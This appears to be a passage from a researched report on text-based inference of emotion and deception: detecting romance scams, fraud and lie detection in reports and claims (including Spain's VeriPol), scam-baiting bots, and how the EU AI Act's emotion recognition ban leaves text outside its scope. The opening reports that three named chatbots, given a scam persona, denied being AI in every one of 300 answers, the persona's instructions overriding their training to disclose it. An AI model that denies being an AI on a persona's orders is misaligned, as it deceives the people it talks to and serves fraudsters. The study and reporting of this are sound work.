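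Asking the partner directly did not help either. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the study's persona and asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. All 300 answers were denials. The models' makers had trained them to admit to being AI, but the persona's instructions overrode that training.

Reliable disclosure that a chat partner is an AI could be valuable, since the AI in Kleinert and colleagues' studies had its advantage only when the researchers labelled it as human. Gressel and colleagues propose that users set their partner a small task that people do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Such puzzles may stop working as models improve. More importantly, they can't show that a human partner is honest. A trafficked worker would pass, and so would the people the dating-app studio hired for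 video calls.

### Detecting the scam across a whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend software that looks for a pattern over time, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on real cases in *PreScam*. They started with 177,989 reports from the public to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, and used language models to turn the usable ones into 11,573 step-by-step conversations. They then tested whether software could detect when the scammer was about to reach the final stage, such as asking for payment.

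The best system, a small language model trained on these cases, had an 83.4% chance of ranking a moment close to the end above an earlier one (its AUC). A baseline that used only the number of turns so far scored 77.6%. General-purpose language models without special training scored lower still, at 63% to 70%. With each system's threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, the warnings came on average only 1.3 to 2 turns before the final stage. In a conversation reconstructed from a victim's summary, a turn could represent minutes or days.

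Every conversation in the test was a scam, so the results show how well software can follow a scam's progress. They don't show whether it can tell a scam from a real romance, which matters more to a dating platform. If scams were as rare as bullying was in the invented example about staff messages, a detector with the same error rates would raise about eleven false flags for each correct one. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a private warning, but not if the platform suspends the account.

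*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot for the messaging app Line that estimates which stage of a romance scam a user's messages describe. The researchers tested it on 152 text samples from Reddit. Of the 28 samples from the stage when the scammer first asks for money, it labelled only 8 correctly, but it assigned the other 20 to the next stage, when the scammer asks for more, so a user would still have received a warning. The researchers tested no ordinary conversations, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The chatbot also can help only users who are already suspicious enough to consult it.

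Few organisations can read the whole conversation. Scam workers move promising targets from dating sites to encrypted apps early, partly to escape the sites' safeguards, so a dating company may hold only the opening messages. Software on the victim's phone could still read the rest. An AI company can see what scammers type into its model and look for patterns across accounts that aren't visible in any single chat, such as thousands of dating personas with one operator. It can then ban the accounts, although gangs, like security contractors, can find ways around a ban.

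### Warnings, payment delays and victim support

The move to an encrypted app is a good time for a dating platform to warn the user, but a general reminder to be careful may achieve little. One victim told Gressel and colleagues that she had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised her caution, apologised for making her uncomfortable and suggested that she help manage his account instead. A better warning would describe the pattern in advance, including the praise for caution and the small withdrawals that succeed.

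Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by role-playing one being trained had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI agent. If half of the people without this lesson gave in, about 37% of those with it would. But the study's scenarios did not involve weeks of affection, and lessons about AI may not help someone who believes they are talking to a person.

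A bank can delay a payment without reading anyone's messages or guessing their feelings. The delay gives the victim time to talk to someone outside the relationship. Scammers often invent urgent deadlines, which suggests that they fear such delays. Still, a victim who has trusted someone for weeks may wait a day and then pay. The first transfers are often small and may appear to earn a profit, so a check on a new payee's first payment could come too early. A delay would probably help most before the first large transfer, especially if a bank employee calls to ask who suggested the investment and whether the customer has ever met them. None of these studies tested a payment delay, so the argument for it is based on how the scam works.

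Software might help with that call. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) presents a system designed to recognise a scam from what customers tell customer-service staff. The system makes no classification during greetings and identity checks, and names a likely scam only when evidence appears, which can take several turns. It would still depend on the customer's honesty, and some of the scammers in OpenAI's cases told their targets to keep the conversations secret.

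People who have already lost money need protection from a second scam. OpenAI described a network that invented at least six law firms and impersonated IC3, offering to recover victims' losses for upfront fees or deposits. It also produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. These scammers hardly needed to infer anyone's mood, since anyone looking for such a service had probably lost money and wanted it back. The FBI warned that the scam exploited victims' emotional state and particularly targeted older people.

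Police and banks could therefore warn victims about recovery scams as soon as they report the first loss, and give them a contact they can verify independently. Victims may also grieve for a relationship that felt real, and shame can stop them from telling friends who might spot the next scam. Gressel and colleagues want governments to treat the coerced workers as trafficking victims too, and to give them legal immunity and help to rebuild their lives. Workers who no longer fear prosecution would also have more reason to tell investigators how the compounds operate.

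## Investigators who look for fraud in the wording of emails, reports and claims

Auditors, insurers and police officers examine the wording of emails, reports and claims, hoping to find traces of fraud. Someone who plans to steal may complain about money or make excuses in advance, and someone who invents a robbery may describe it more vaguely than a real victim would. The investigators' tools analyse only words, typed or transcribed. Lie detectors that measure a voice, face or pulse use different evidence, so their accuracy doesn't show how well lies can be detected from wording.

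### The fraud triangle in staff email

The fraud triangle is a model of why people commit fraud. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Fraud Triangle*, Steve Albrecht coined the term, drawing on criminological research by Edwin Sutherland and Donald Cressey. The triangle's three points are pressure (such as a gambling problem), opportunity (such as an account nobody checks) and rationalisation (the excuse that lets people steal with a clear conscience). The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *The "Fraud Triangle"* gives sample excuses, including "I'll pay the money back" and "They don't pay me enough". The model reached US accountants through the auditing standard SAS 99, according to IRMI's *Seek the symptoms of fraud*.

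Forensic accountants use the fraud triangle to search staff email. They list phrases that might reveal each of its three elements, and look first at employees whose messages match more than one list. "Behind on the mortgage" might count towards pressure, "nobody checks" towards opportunity and "they owe me" towards rationalisation.

Opportunity is the hardest of these to find in email. IRMI's examples are a bartender who pours friends extra scotch and a cashier who rings up a false refund in an empty shop. Neither has a reason to write to anyone about it, and an auditor would learn more from the stock count or the refund records.

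SAS 99 states that the three conditions "are generally present when fraud occurs", but many honest employees also have debts, access to money and a low opinion of their salary. People also write "They don't pay me enough" to colleagues before they join a union. A search of every mailbox will therefore mostly find ordinary grumbling. Searching makes more sense once auditors have found a suspicious payment and want to read the messages of the few people who approved it.

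### Why general word lists misread company reports

A word list also has to suit the kind of document. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied the Harvard Dictionary, a widely used general list, to the annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Almost three-quarters of the words the list counted as negative are not usually negative in finance. An earlier summary of the paper by Alpha Architect (2011) gives "tax", "board", "foreign", "vice" and "liability" as examples, so a report can score as more negative just because it mentions taxes or vice-presidents.

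Diction, another general word list, did no better. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (Loughran and McDonald, 2015) found that about 83% of Diction's optimistic words and 70% of its pessimistic ones were probably misclassified in company reports. More than 45% of the pessimistic words Diction counted were "not" and "no".

Loughran and McDonald built a word list for finance, which seems to capture the tone of business documents better. But they published it, so companies can avoid the words on it. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* reports that some now replace those words with synonyms that aren't listed. A company that is hiding something has more reason than most to do this.

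### Executives' calls and annual reports

The best-known early test used calls in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts, and truthful otherwise. They then built models that used only the words spoken, based on categories of words that psychologists had linked to lying.

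The models beat random guessing by 6% to 16% on calls that were not used to train them, and did at least as well as models based on accounting figures. An earlier version of the paper gave accuracies of 50% to 65%. Deceptive executives referred more often to what everyone supposedly knows and used fewer mildly positive words. These results might help an auditor decide which calls to examine first, but they are far too weak to support an accusation. The labels are also uncertain, because a correction shows that the figures were wrong but doesn't show that the speaker knew it, and some of the "truthful" calls may involve frauds that nobody discovered.

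Language models can read a whole annual report, but they have not clearly improved on this. Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *EDINET-Bench*, tested models on 224 Japanese annual reports. Companies had later amended 122 of these for reasons that pointed to fraud. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a 73% chance of ranking a fraudulent report above an honest one when it received both the text and the figures, and 63% with the financial tables alone. A random forest, an older method that combines many simple decision trees, reached 75% without any text. (It had learned from 865 labelled examples, while the language models had none.)

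The text clearly helped Claude, but perhaps for reasons other than deceptive wording. Some models' explanations mentioned that a company had a reputable auditor, which is a reason to trust the company rather than a sign of honest writing. Fraud was also far more common in the test than in reality. More than half of the test reports were fraudulent, while the researchers found 668 fraud-related amendments among roughly 41,700 annual reports, or about 1.6%.

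*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a harder test that came a year later, contains 294 passages in which companies had misled investors, according to US enforcement records. Eight language models had to decide from each passage alone whether it was misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised 4% of the passages, and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, recognised 24.5%. The set had no honest passages, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that called every passage misleading would have scored 100%.

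In another task, the same models received a company's original figures, its corrected figures and the management's explanation for its results. Every model labelled at least 33 of the 34 explanations misleading. This task included no honest cases either, so the models may have treated any correction as a sign of deceit. Still, an accountant would expect the contrast, because a passage that credits rising sales to customer demand reads the same whether or not the company booked next year's sales early. Newer models may do better, but they can't detect information that the company left out of the passage.

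### Lies in general

Researchers have also studied lying outside finance, where they can ask people to lie and then check the software's guesses. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work and pooled results from 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Trained people using detailed manual checklists reach about 70%.

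More sophisticated software made little difference. Transformer models trained for the task were about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than traditional statistical models, while large language models, which researchers mostly prompted rather than trained, were about one point less accurate. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the latest models.

Even 74% may overstate the software's accuracy. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. A quarter used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A model could do well on those by distinguishing the two sources. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered its accuracy by nearly five percentage points on average, and in some studies accuracy fell to chance.

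In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried to remove such accidental clues. They asked people to argue for a statement and counted the argument as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, even if it was true. None of the usual verbal signs of lying was significantly linked to deception in the English or German texts, and the models did little better than guessing. Language models tended to label the writers honest, apparently because they treated a correct statement as a sincere one. When the researchers told them to reason step by step, the models tended to label writers as liars instead.

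Fraud is also hard to detect because many fraudulent claims are mostly true. A burglary victim may claim for a laptop that was stolen and a camera that never existed. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best model was 64% accurate at distinguishing honest statements from those with embedded lies.

Loconte and colleagues nevertheless defend the software as the best method available. Without help, people detect lies at little better than chance, and professionals are often confident but no more accurate. That is a good reason not to rely on an officer's hunch. But software can screen everyone, not just the few people an officer suspects, and most people are honest. If 1 claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, under 1% of the claims it flags will be fraudulent.

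### VeriPol and robbery reports in Spain

In 2018, Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, software that uses the text of a robbery report to estimate whether the robbery happened. Its purposes included saving police time and preventing insurance fraud, such as a claim for a phone that nobody stole, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*.

VeriPol's developers, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, trained it on 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 588 were labelled false, as described in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018). The training identified words that were more common in each group. "Lawyer", "insurance" and "back" made a report look false, while "bus" and "number plate" made it look true, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The World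 Economic Forum (2018) noted that false reports also tended to be shorter and to contain few details about the attacker. But true reports can also contain words linked to false ones, because real victims may have insurance or be attacked from behind.

The labels were also open to doubt. Scientific American reported that they came from closed cases, in which a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to inventing the crime. AlgorithmWatch adds that one police officer had reviewed and classified all the reports over two years. To the extent that the labels rest on that officer's judgment, VeriPol learned to predict which complainants an experienced officer would disbelieve.

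In a June 2017 pilot in Málaga and Murcia, 83.5% of the people whose reports VeriPol flagged confessed to lying. Some may have confessed falsely, or given up, to end an uncomfortable interview with an officer who already suspected them, so the figure may overstate VeriPol's accuracy.

VeriPol's developers reported that it wrongly flagged 5% of true reports and missed 11% of false ones. Official statistics put false reports at 4% of the total, and at that rate about 43% of the reports VeriPol flagged would actually be false. The developers thought the real rate was much higher and used 57%, a figure from the police department that had exposed the most false reports. At that rate, 96% of flagged reports would be false.

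Figures from actual use fit the lower estimate better. The interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. If 57% of complaints had been false, it should have flagged more than half. With a 5% error rate, it would have flagged one in 20 even if every complaint had been true. (The ministry may have meant confirmed cases. Police treated 2,338 of the 49,702 complaints they ran through VeriPol in 2019 as false, or 4.7%, using other evidence as well.)

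When VeriPol flagged a complaint, police investigated further and recorded it as false only after the person admitted that it was. This protected people from being judged guilty on VeriPol's score alone. But inventing a crime is an offence in Spain, so a flag could still turn a robbery victim into a suspect.

Victims would have found it hard to contest a flag. The police published no procedure for doing so, and it is unclear whether officers told people that software had flagged them. Civio asked the ministry how VeriPol worked, and Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to answer. The ministry sent links to press releases. Even knowing the word list might not have helped a victim, because officers rewrite complaints in their own words and the suspicious phrase might have been the officer's.

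Use of VeriPol had fallen sharply by 2022, when police ran only 3,762 complaints through it. A University of Valencia report criticised the tool's small training sample, its assumption that most reports were false and its lack of transparency. The police stopped using it in October 2024. The ministry said this was because it was not valid in court proceedings, although officers had used it for six years to help decide whom to question.

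Insurance companies can buy software that works in a similar way. *How NLP-Based Systems Combat Fraud*, a trade article from Insurance Thought Leadership, claims that emotional clues and unusual wording can trigger an investigation. It lists "excessive details" as a warning sign, whereas VeriPol's developers associated lying with too few details. Either system could therefore make an honest person look suspicious because of how much detail they gave.

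### Tools that analyse the scammer

Scam detection software on a phone uses similar methods to protect the phone's owner. It analyses incoming texts or a conversation and warns the owner if they resemble a scam. Many scams eventually involve a recognisable step, such as installing an unfamiliar trading app, so the software does not have to detect a lie from style alone. If the analysis runs on the phone, nobody else needs to see the messages or the result.

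Building such tools requires examples of long scam conversations, which are scarce. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system built to collect them. It poses as 37 invented people with jobs, hobbies and synthetic selfies, and waits for scammers to contact them on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. A language model instructed to seem lonely and trusting then writes the replies.

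Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 suspected scam accounts made contact, and the researchers engaged with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63% of these conversations, usually early, whereas payment details typically appeared after 70 messages or more. Almost all the scammers tried to build rapport, but fewer than 7% used urgency. A phone that scanned messages only for threats and deadlines would miss most of these scams, just as the safety filters missed those in the romance-baiting test.

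The researchers took steps to protect people who might not be scammers. CHATTERBOX never started a conversation, and it stopped replying when the other person did. A person had to approve the first ten exchanges with each contact, and the team ended any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers also removed contact details from the transcripts and did not try to identify anyone, which protects any trafficked workers who wrote the messages. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a similar system for email, built by other researchers, in which people can approve the replies.

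| Tool | Whose words it analyses | Who sees the result | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud search of email | Employees | Employer or auditor | An investigation, perhaps dismissal |
| VeriPol | People who report a robbery | Police | Questioning as a suspect |
| Scam detection on a phone | People who write to the owner | The owner | A needless warning or an ignored message |
| CHATTERBOX | People who contact a fake profile | Researchers | A short conversation with a bot |

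The same error rate is much easier to accept in the lower half of the table. A phone's owner usually knows whether a message about a new bank account really comes from their landlord, and can ring the landlord to check. The owner also has little power over the sender. An insurer or employer has less context and can refuse a claim or end someone's career.

These differences depend on how people use the tools, so they can change. If a phone company passed its warnings to the police, scam detection would become surveillance of everyone who sends a text. A security service could also adapt CHATTERBOX to befriend activists. Commercial safety training might not prevent this, since Spokoyny and colleagues switched to newer open models with fewer restrictions after early models often refused to play the victim.

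### Evidence, reasons and audits by language

The most useful safeguard is a rule that nobody acts against a person without evidence independent of the wording. For an insurer, this could be a receipt, a repair estimate or a medical record. Software can help find it. The insurance trade article also describes comparing the injuries on a claim form with those in the medical reports, which is a much better use of a language model than looking for a guilty tone. A contradiction can be an innocent mistake, but an investigator can check it.

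A confession that follows a flag is weaker corroboration, because the flag may have influenced the interview. Having an employee approve each flag is not enough either. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie detector less accurate, and others in which people trusted the software too much.

Rules could also require insurers and police to give the person their reasons. This would help most when the reason is a fact the person can answer. For example, if the claim form mentions the left wrist and the hospital record the right, the claimant can ask the hospital to correct its notes. But someone whose score rose because they used the word "insurance" can only protest that it's a normal word to use. Publishing all the cues would also help dishonest claimants avoid them, as companies have learned to avoid words on the finance list. If an investigator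 can't give a reason without revealing the cues, the cues are probably too weak to justify action.

As with the depression diagnoses, a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Loconte and colleagues recommend simpler models that people can understand wherever more complex ones add little accuracy, which their figures suggest is the case in much of the field.

Error audits by language group are necessary because the research is narrow. About 82% of the studies in Loconte and colleagues' review used only English texts. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which people using a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts, as liars supposedly do, even when they were telling the truth. They also cite evidence that liars use "I" less in some cultures and more in others. The Eticas Foundation's *VeriPol* raised the concern that the Spanish software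 might flag non-native speakers and less educated people more often. Phone warnings need the same audit, since landlords could stop replying to a tenant whose awkward English triggers one.

An auditor would collect claims from native and second-language speakers that independent evidence had shown to be honest, and compare how often the tool flagged each group. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of native speakers and 15% of second-language speakers, the auditor needs about 700 honest claims from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small insurer may not have that many, but it could pool its data with other insurers or have the vendor run the test. Even if the audit showed that the tool treats both groups alike, the tool could still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

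## The European Union's ban on emotion recognition, and why text falls outside it

The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, but the ban does not cover software that analyses only what people write. For example, it prohibits an employer in Paris from using cameras to work out which staff are angry, but not from running sentiment analysis on their chat messages. Other laws may still restrict that analysis.

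### What the ban covers

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it applies only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
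4. The system's purpose is neither medical nor to do with safety.

Both the provider that sells the system and the deployer that uses it can break the law. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a provider cannot avoid the ban by saying its product detects an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue are excluded because they are physical states. Software may also count how often a newsreader smiles, as long as it does not infer that the newsreader is happy.

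The ban covers workplaces, including home offices, video calls and job interviews, and protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees. In education, it extends to online courses and admission tests. It does not protect customers, so a call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger but not its own staff's.

The ban has narrow exceptions for therapy and safety. The therapeutic exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression in employees, even to help them. It may measure stress where a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, for example around heavy machinery, but it may not use the results to judge anyone's performance.

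### How someone types and what they type

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers only to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The limit to biometric data comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The ban does not use this defined term, but the European Commission applies the definition to it so that the ban has a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

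The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Behavioural characteristics include a person's walk, voice, eye movements and typing rhythm.

If an employer uses one program to infer stress from how an employee types and another to infer it from what the employee writes, only the first breaks the ban, even if both results go to the same manager. For example, when an employee writes "Happy to take that on" in the company chat, the first program might measure the pauses between keystrokes and the pressure on each key, and conclude that the employee is stressed. The second might reach the same conclusion from the text of the employee's messages that week, which include "I can't do another weekend of this."

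| What the software analyses | What it infers | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing rhythm | Stress | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Typing rhythm | Fatigue | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| The words typed | Stress | No, because the words are not biometric data |
| The words and the typing rhythm | Stress | Yes, because part of the data is biometric |

The Commission's guidelines draw the same contrast. Their example of text analysis is a system that detects the tone of an article, which is far less intrusive than analysing a private message to a colleague. But the guidelines exclude from the ban any inference that does not rely on biometric data, including inferences from the text of a private message.

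Some cases are harder to classify. Chat software may record that someone rewrote a message four times and sent it at 3 a.m. That is behaviour, but it is very different from the fine movements of typing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises the case of a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The ban should apply if the tool uses the sound of people's voices. If it analyses only the finished transcript, the employer could argue that the ban does not apply because the tool is analysing text.

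The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whose definition covers only data that can uniquely identify a person. The Forum points out that, according to a recital, or explanatory note, in the AI Act, the Act's definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If a court did so, even the keystroke program might fall outside the ban, as long as its measurements could not identify the employee.

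A related ban on working out people's political opinions, religion or trade union membership also covers only biometric data. The Commission says that sorting people by their social media activity falls outside it. For example, this ban stops a company from using photographs of employees' faces to guess who belongs to a union, but not from using their posts.

### Reasons for the line, and objections

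The Commission's stated reason for excluding text is consistency within the Act. There are also practical arguments for the exclusion. People choose their words and can leave things out, whereas few can control the rhythm of their typing. A ban that covered all text might also prohibit software that suggests more polite wording or detects bullying. It could conflict with laws such as California's, which in effect require some chatbot companies to detect suicidal thoughts.

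Choosing their words protects people less if they do not know that software is analysing what they write. If they do know, they may write less honestly.

The Act's stated reasons for the ban do not clearly justify excluding text either. Its recitals cite the limited reliability of emotion recognition and how expression of emotion varies between cultures and situations. Text has similar problems, as the research on depression in Facebook posts showed. The recitals also cite the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and pupils, but an employer has the same power over its staff whether it analyses their faces or their messages.

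EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) went much further than the Commission later did, calling for a ban on emotion recognition in all contexts. EPIC was responding to a request for views from the Dutch data protection authority, less than two months before the EU's ban took effect. It urged the authority to allow no exceptions at work or in education, even for medicine or safety. It argued that a tired driver, for example, needs limits on driving hours and compulsory breaks rather than software that infers emotions.

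EPIC also wanted the ban to depend on a system's effect, so that companies could not avoid it by describing their products differently. It cited Retorio, which said its coaching software only checked facial expressions, although the software also told employees how others might interpret those expressions emotionally.

EPIC listed text among the sources that emotion recognition systems use, along with video, audio and physiological data. It did not directly discuss whether the ban should exclude text, and its scientific case rests mainly on research into faces. But some of its evidence of harm concerns writing. It described schools that outed students by tracking their online searches, and cited a survey in which 58% of students said monitoring made them hold back their honest thoughts. This evidence supports covering text better than the research on faces does.

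The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A lawyer could argue that the ban should cover text because legislators deliberately left the defined term out of Article 5(1)(f), but this argument is probably weak, since the recital that explains the ban describes the dangers of inferring emotions from biometric data.

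### Whether language models weaken the line

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, an employer that wanted to infer emotions from text usually needed a word list or a specially trained classifier. Now it needs only an export of the company chat and a one-line instruction to a language model. An employer that is not allowed to infer stress from employees' typing rhythm can therefore look for it in their messages instead.

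The ban stops the employer from inferring emotions from typing rhythm but allows it to infer them from text, which may also be more useful. Typing rhythm might suggest that someone is stressed, but their messages can show that they blame a particular manager and are thinking of leaving.

If a model that processes speech directly infers distress when a worker says "I'm fine", it may have relied on the words, the tone or both. An inspector could run a transcript of the conversation through the model and compare the results, but this would not prove what the model relied on in the original call.

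The legal definition can still be applied, because an inspector can usually find out whether a system receives a voice, a face or keystroke timings. But language models have made it a poorer guide to which systems cause harm. Their guesses about individuals remain unreliable, but so are many of the biometric inferences that the Act already bans, so the case for treating text more leniently at work is weaker than it was in 2021. A better rule would depend on who has power over the writer and what they do with the result, with an exception for urgent help.

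### Manipulation, vulnerability and crime prediction

Other bans in the AI Act apply whatever kind of data a system uses. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Romance-baiting by an AI persona would almost certainly qualify, although the gangs behind such scams are unlikely to comply.

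Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. A debt adviser's chatbot that steered bankrupt people into ruinous loans could break this rule. Sadness alone probably would not count as a vulnerability, because people of any age, health or income can be sad.

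Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting, solely from profiling or someone's personality, whether that person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, which can include analysing their posts. A police force that scored residents' posts for anger to predict who would become violent would probably break this ban.

The ban does not apply when software supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, officers could use a language model to search the messages of a suspect whom a witness saw at the scene. The European Commission says that anything police combine with a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so they could not avoid the ban by adding a trivial detail.

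Spain's VeriPol would probably have fallen outside the ban in Article 5(1)(d). The Commission describes that ban as forward-looking, whereas VeriPol judged whether someone had already lied. The ban is therefore more relevant to software that looks for a "proclivity for violence" than to most text-based lie detectors.

### High-risk rules for work, education and borders

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but imposes duties such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy testing. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the list with this year's changes to the Act. The list includes emotion recognition, but only when it is based on biometric data. Other entries do not depend on the type of data, so they can cover text.

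In employment, the list includes AI that selects applicants, influences promotion or dismissal, or monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which also apply this entry to freelancers and platform workers. The guidelines' examples include software that allocates work using a score based partly on how quickly people respond to emails.

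Providers can claim an exemption from the high-risk category for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Having a manager make the final decision does not exempt a system either.

The education entries on the high-risk list cover admissions, the assessment of learning, decisions about the level of education a person can access, and cheating in tests. None mentions looking for signs of suicide or violence. If a European school scanned pupils' writing for such signs, as Gaggle does in the United States, the scanning would seem to fall outside both the list and the emotion recognition ban. This gap is serious because such software has raised many false alarms in American schools.

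At borders, the list covers polygraphs "or similar tools", assessments of a traveller's security or health risk, and help with deciding asylum and visa applications. If a European border agency used software like CBP's ONYX to judge whether a traveller was dangerous, the system would be high-risk but legal. Similar entries for the police could cover text-based lie detectors such as VeriPol. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, so much of the surveillance by intelligence services falls outside it.

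### What the 2026 digital omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus on AI". The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

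Systems on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities that use these older systems have until August 2030 to comply. A vendor therefore has a reason to release a product early and change it as little as possible. Replacing the product's language model might count as a significant change, which could make this strategy hard to sustain.

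The omnibus amended Article 5 to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It left the emotion recognition ban unchanged, and that ban still does not cover text. The Commission must review the list of banned practices every year, so the question of extending it to text can come up again.

### Inferred mental health and data protection law

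The GDPR applies to text about an identifiable person, so companies already need a legal basis for analysing someone's messages. Article 9 also bars them from processing sensitive data, including data about mental health, unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent.

In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-184/20 that inferred data can be sensitive too. The case concerned a Lithuanian law requiring declarations of interests to be published online. The court held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner could amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could deduce it from the name.

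The court went further in a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), holding that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 (C-21/23), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers might be buying them for someone else.

None of these cases concerned mood software. But if a company labels a named employee "probably depressed", the label should count as health data under this reasoning, even if it is wrong. "Irritated on Tuesday" probably would not count. Labels such as "stressed" or "lonely" are less clear, and a court might look at how long the company tracked the person and how it used the result.

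Employers and schools probably can't rely on consent. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people are free to refuse, and EPIC argues that pupils rarely can. Employees who need to keep their jobs often can't either.

### A mood dashboard for staff chat

Suppose a company's software scores the messages in its staff chat and shows managers each team's average mood. The emotion recognition ban does not apply, because the software uses only text. If the software also analysed voices and faces on video calls, the ban would apply, even if the purpose was to prevent conflict in the team.

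The AI Act's high-risk rules may apply to the dashboard from December 2027. Until then, a European employer that buys it has no duties under those rules. The vendor could argue that the rules do not cover the dashboard because a team's average does not evaluate any individual. That argument would be more convincing for a department of 500 than for a team of four, and it would fail if the software kept a score for each person.

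The GDPR already requires the employer to justify the analysis, tell staff about it and collect no more data than it needs. A quarterly average for a large department might meet these requirements. A list of named employees at risk of burnout would be much harder to defend, because it would probably contain health data and so require an Article 9 exception.

### A shop that targets lonely customers

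Suppose an online shop's chatbot infers from late-night messages that a customer is lonely, then offers an expensive subscription to a "friendship club". The emotion recognition ban does not protect customers, so it would not apply even if the shop analysed their voices. Voice analysis would make the system high-risk, and since August 2026 the shop would have had to tell customers about it, but neither rule applies to a system that uses only text.

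The bans on manipulation and exploitation could apply, but they would be hard to enforce. Loneliness does not clearly result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, though a regulator might accept that an isolated pensioner's does. The regulator would also need to show significant harm, which would include losing one's savings but probably not losing €15 a month.

Consumer law may offer better protection. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices cover conduct that breaches professional diligence and distorts consumers' economic behaviour, and they do not require significant harm. The shop would also need a legal basis under the GDPR to infer that a customer is lonely, and probably explicit consent to infer depression. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data to target advertisements, but it might not cover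 a shop that sells only its own products.

### Enforcement so far

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the emotion recognition ban. They do not seem to have published any such fines yet.

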